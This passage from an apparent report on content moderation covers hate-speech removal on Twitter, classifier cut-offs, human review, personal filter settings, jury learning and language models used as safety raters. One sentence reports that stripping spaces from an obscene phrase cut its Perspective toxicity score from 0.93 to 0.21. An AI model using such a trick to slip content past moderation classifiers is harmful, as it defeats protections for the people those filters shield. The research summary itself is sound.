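Low rater agreement can't easily explain this. Kappa was lower for scams than for hate, averaging 0.25 across languages, yet scams disappeared far more often. Scams are rare, which lowers kappa, and raters gave the same answer about them more than 97 per cent of the time. Removal of hateful tweets was also unrelated to how many raters had called them hateful. Users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Twitter's data did not distinguish these deletions from removals by the platform.

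Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could do better. No cut-off on any model caught most of the hateful tweets without also catching a lot of harmless ones. Even among the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent of tweets, 38 per cent were offensive but not hateful. But the models ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2 per cent of scores.

Those averages show why a useful ranking can still make a poor automatic filter. Only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, so 10,000 tweets would include about 29 hateful ones. The top 3.2 per cent, or 320 tweets, would include 14 or 15 of those. Blocking all 320 would remove about 21 other tweets for every hateful one. Reviewing them is more practical. If reviewers check 100 tweets an hour and earn $20 an hour, as the study assumes, having three people review each tweet would take 9.6 hours of work in total and cost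 $192.

The researchers simulated such a system, in which moderators first reviewed tweets that combined a high score with many early likes, replies and shares. With the numbers of moderators Twitter reported, it would have prevented 24.5 per cent of engagement with hate. Preventing 80 per cent in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9 per cent. The researchers seem to have assumed that moderators always recognise hate. Given a kappa of 0.50, real moderators would miss some hateful tweets and remove some acceptable ones.

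### Alternatives to a single cut-off

**Human review of a middle band.** An operator can set two cut-offs, pass everything below the lower one, block everything above the upper one and send the rest to human reviewers. With a single cut-off, the software would decide items near it automatically, and another panel might easily reverse those decisions. Using two cut-offs works only if the scores above the upper one are reliable, and the Twitter results suggest that for rare harms they may not be. In that case, the review band would have to extend to the top of the scale, and the software would decide only what to pass.

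Review also leaves disagreement unresolved, because the operator still has to decide how many reviewers must object before it removes a comment. If the operator uses the model's confidence to choose which comments to review, it will miss many that people disagree about, because confidence is only weakly related to human disagreement.

A filter can warn, hide or remove at different score levels instead of simply blocking. Talk, a commenting system described in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, uses Perspective with a default cut-off of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, its author gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, a moderator decides.

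A mistaken warning harms an author much less than a mistaken removal, so raters' disagreements near the cut-off matter less when a filter only warns. But authors can use the warning to test ways around the filter. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, removing the spaces between the words of an obscene phrase lowered its Perspective score from 0.93 to 0.21.

A filter that takes stronger action on worse content must score how severe the content is rather than how likely it is to be harmful. Each extra severity level adds a boundary on which raters can disagree.

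An operator may want a lower cut-off for threats than for obscenities, because missing a threat usually does more harm. Separate cut-offs can also correct for a model whose scores run too high in one category. But people agree even less about categories than about toxicity. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the median kappa for categories was 0.10. Even when all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose exactly the same categories only 0.4 per cent of the time.

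One rater might label "go jump off the Brooklyn Bridge" a threat and another an insult. If the filter assigns each comment to a single category, the choice of category could determine whether the comment stays up. A filter that scores every category and acts when any score passes that category's cut-off avoids this problem, but it will flag more comments overall.

Letting readers choose their own cut-offs works well when they disagree about what they want to see, because one reader can hide swearing without hiding it from others. Personal cut-offs can account for some readers being stricter than others, but not for readers ranking harms in a different order. A reader who minds religious insults but not swearing needs a separate setting for each, because no single cut-off on a general toxicity score will hide the insults and show the swearing.

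Personal filter settings are unsuitable when the harm falls on someone other than the person who chose the setting. Examples include calls to harass a town councillor, credible threats, incitement to violence, sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. A user who wants an AI to give instructions for poisoning someone would choose the most permissive setting, and the victim would have no say.

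Hate speech is harder to classify because hiding it spares a reader distress but does not stop it from persuading others to discriminate. Profanity, gore in fiction and legal sexual content for adults are better suited to personal settings. Severity alone is not a safe guide to which content users should control, since Ji and colleagues' minor level includes some insults and small privacy breaches that affect other people. The 70 per cent overlap between hiding and removal in Kumar and colleagues' survey also suggests that many people would not be satisfied with a setting that protected only themselves.

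Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual raters would judge a comment. The operator chooses which kinds of people make up the jury, and the filter follows their combined predicted verdict. A forum could give more jury seats to people from the group that a comment targets.

A jury makes the choice of raters visible and lets an operator change it without collecting every label again, but it does not determine who should be on the jury. A small jury can also misrepresent the group its members come from, because people within a group disagree so much. The verdict also depends on how accurately a model predicts individual judgments, and the best models in PluriHarms were off by almost 20 points out of 100. Finally, a jury helps with differing values, but not with careless raters or unclear instructions.

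### Language models as raters

Using language models as raters would make many of these systems cheaper. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models label posts on X about the 2024 US election. Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $8.97 with a model, compared with an estimated $130 with one crowd worker.

The models agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did. For hate speech, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.62 between pairs of models and 0.32 between pairs of workers. The same pattern held for conspiracy theories (0.75 and 0.43) and satire (0.53 and 0.16). The human figures come from a sample of 1,000 posts and only 34 workers, so they are less certain.

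High agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. They may share mistakes because they learned from similar text, and all six received the same prompt. On hate speech, their agreement with the majority of three crowd workers ranged from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Part of the shortfall arises because the workers often disagree, which makes their majority not very reliable. But combining three models brought average agreement only to 0.43, below GPT-4o alone, and combining five did slightly worse. If the models' errors had been independent, adding more models should have helped more.

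The models also differed in strictness, labelling between 4.3 and 8.6 per cent of posts as hate speech. Changing the model could therefore double the number of posts a filter flags, even under the same written policy. An operator can correct for this only if the model produces a score. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech but also flagged far too many other tweets. Because it gave only a label, there was no cut-off that could be raised to reduce those errors.

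In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge the safety of 141 AI replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Messing varied the judge, the wording of the instructions and other settings, and estimated how much each contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety score.

| Source of uncertainty | Share |
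|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies within a category | 20.8% |
| Judges reacting differently to particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions in general | under 0.5% |

The first row corresponds to rater strictness and the third to personal reactions. These shares apply to an average over all the replies, where judges' reactions to particular replies largely cancel out but their differences in strictness do not. A filter decides on one item at a time, so the reactions don't cancel out. Messing's formula divides the variance in the third row, but not the first, by the number of replies, 141. Without that division, the variance from judges' reactions to particular replies is about 50 times the variance from their differences in strictness. Giving each judge its own cut-off would improve the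 average but leave most disagreements about single replies in place.

Averaging scores from several judges reduces both kinds of difference. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error of the average score by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Messing recommends a small pilot with a broad set of models before choosing the judges, and notes that only a comparison with human labels or known answers can show which judge is most accurate.
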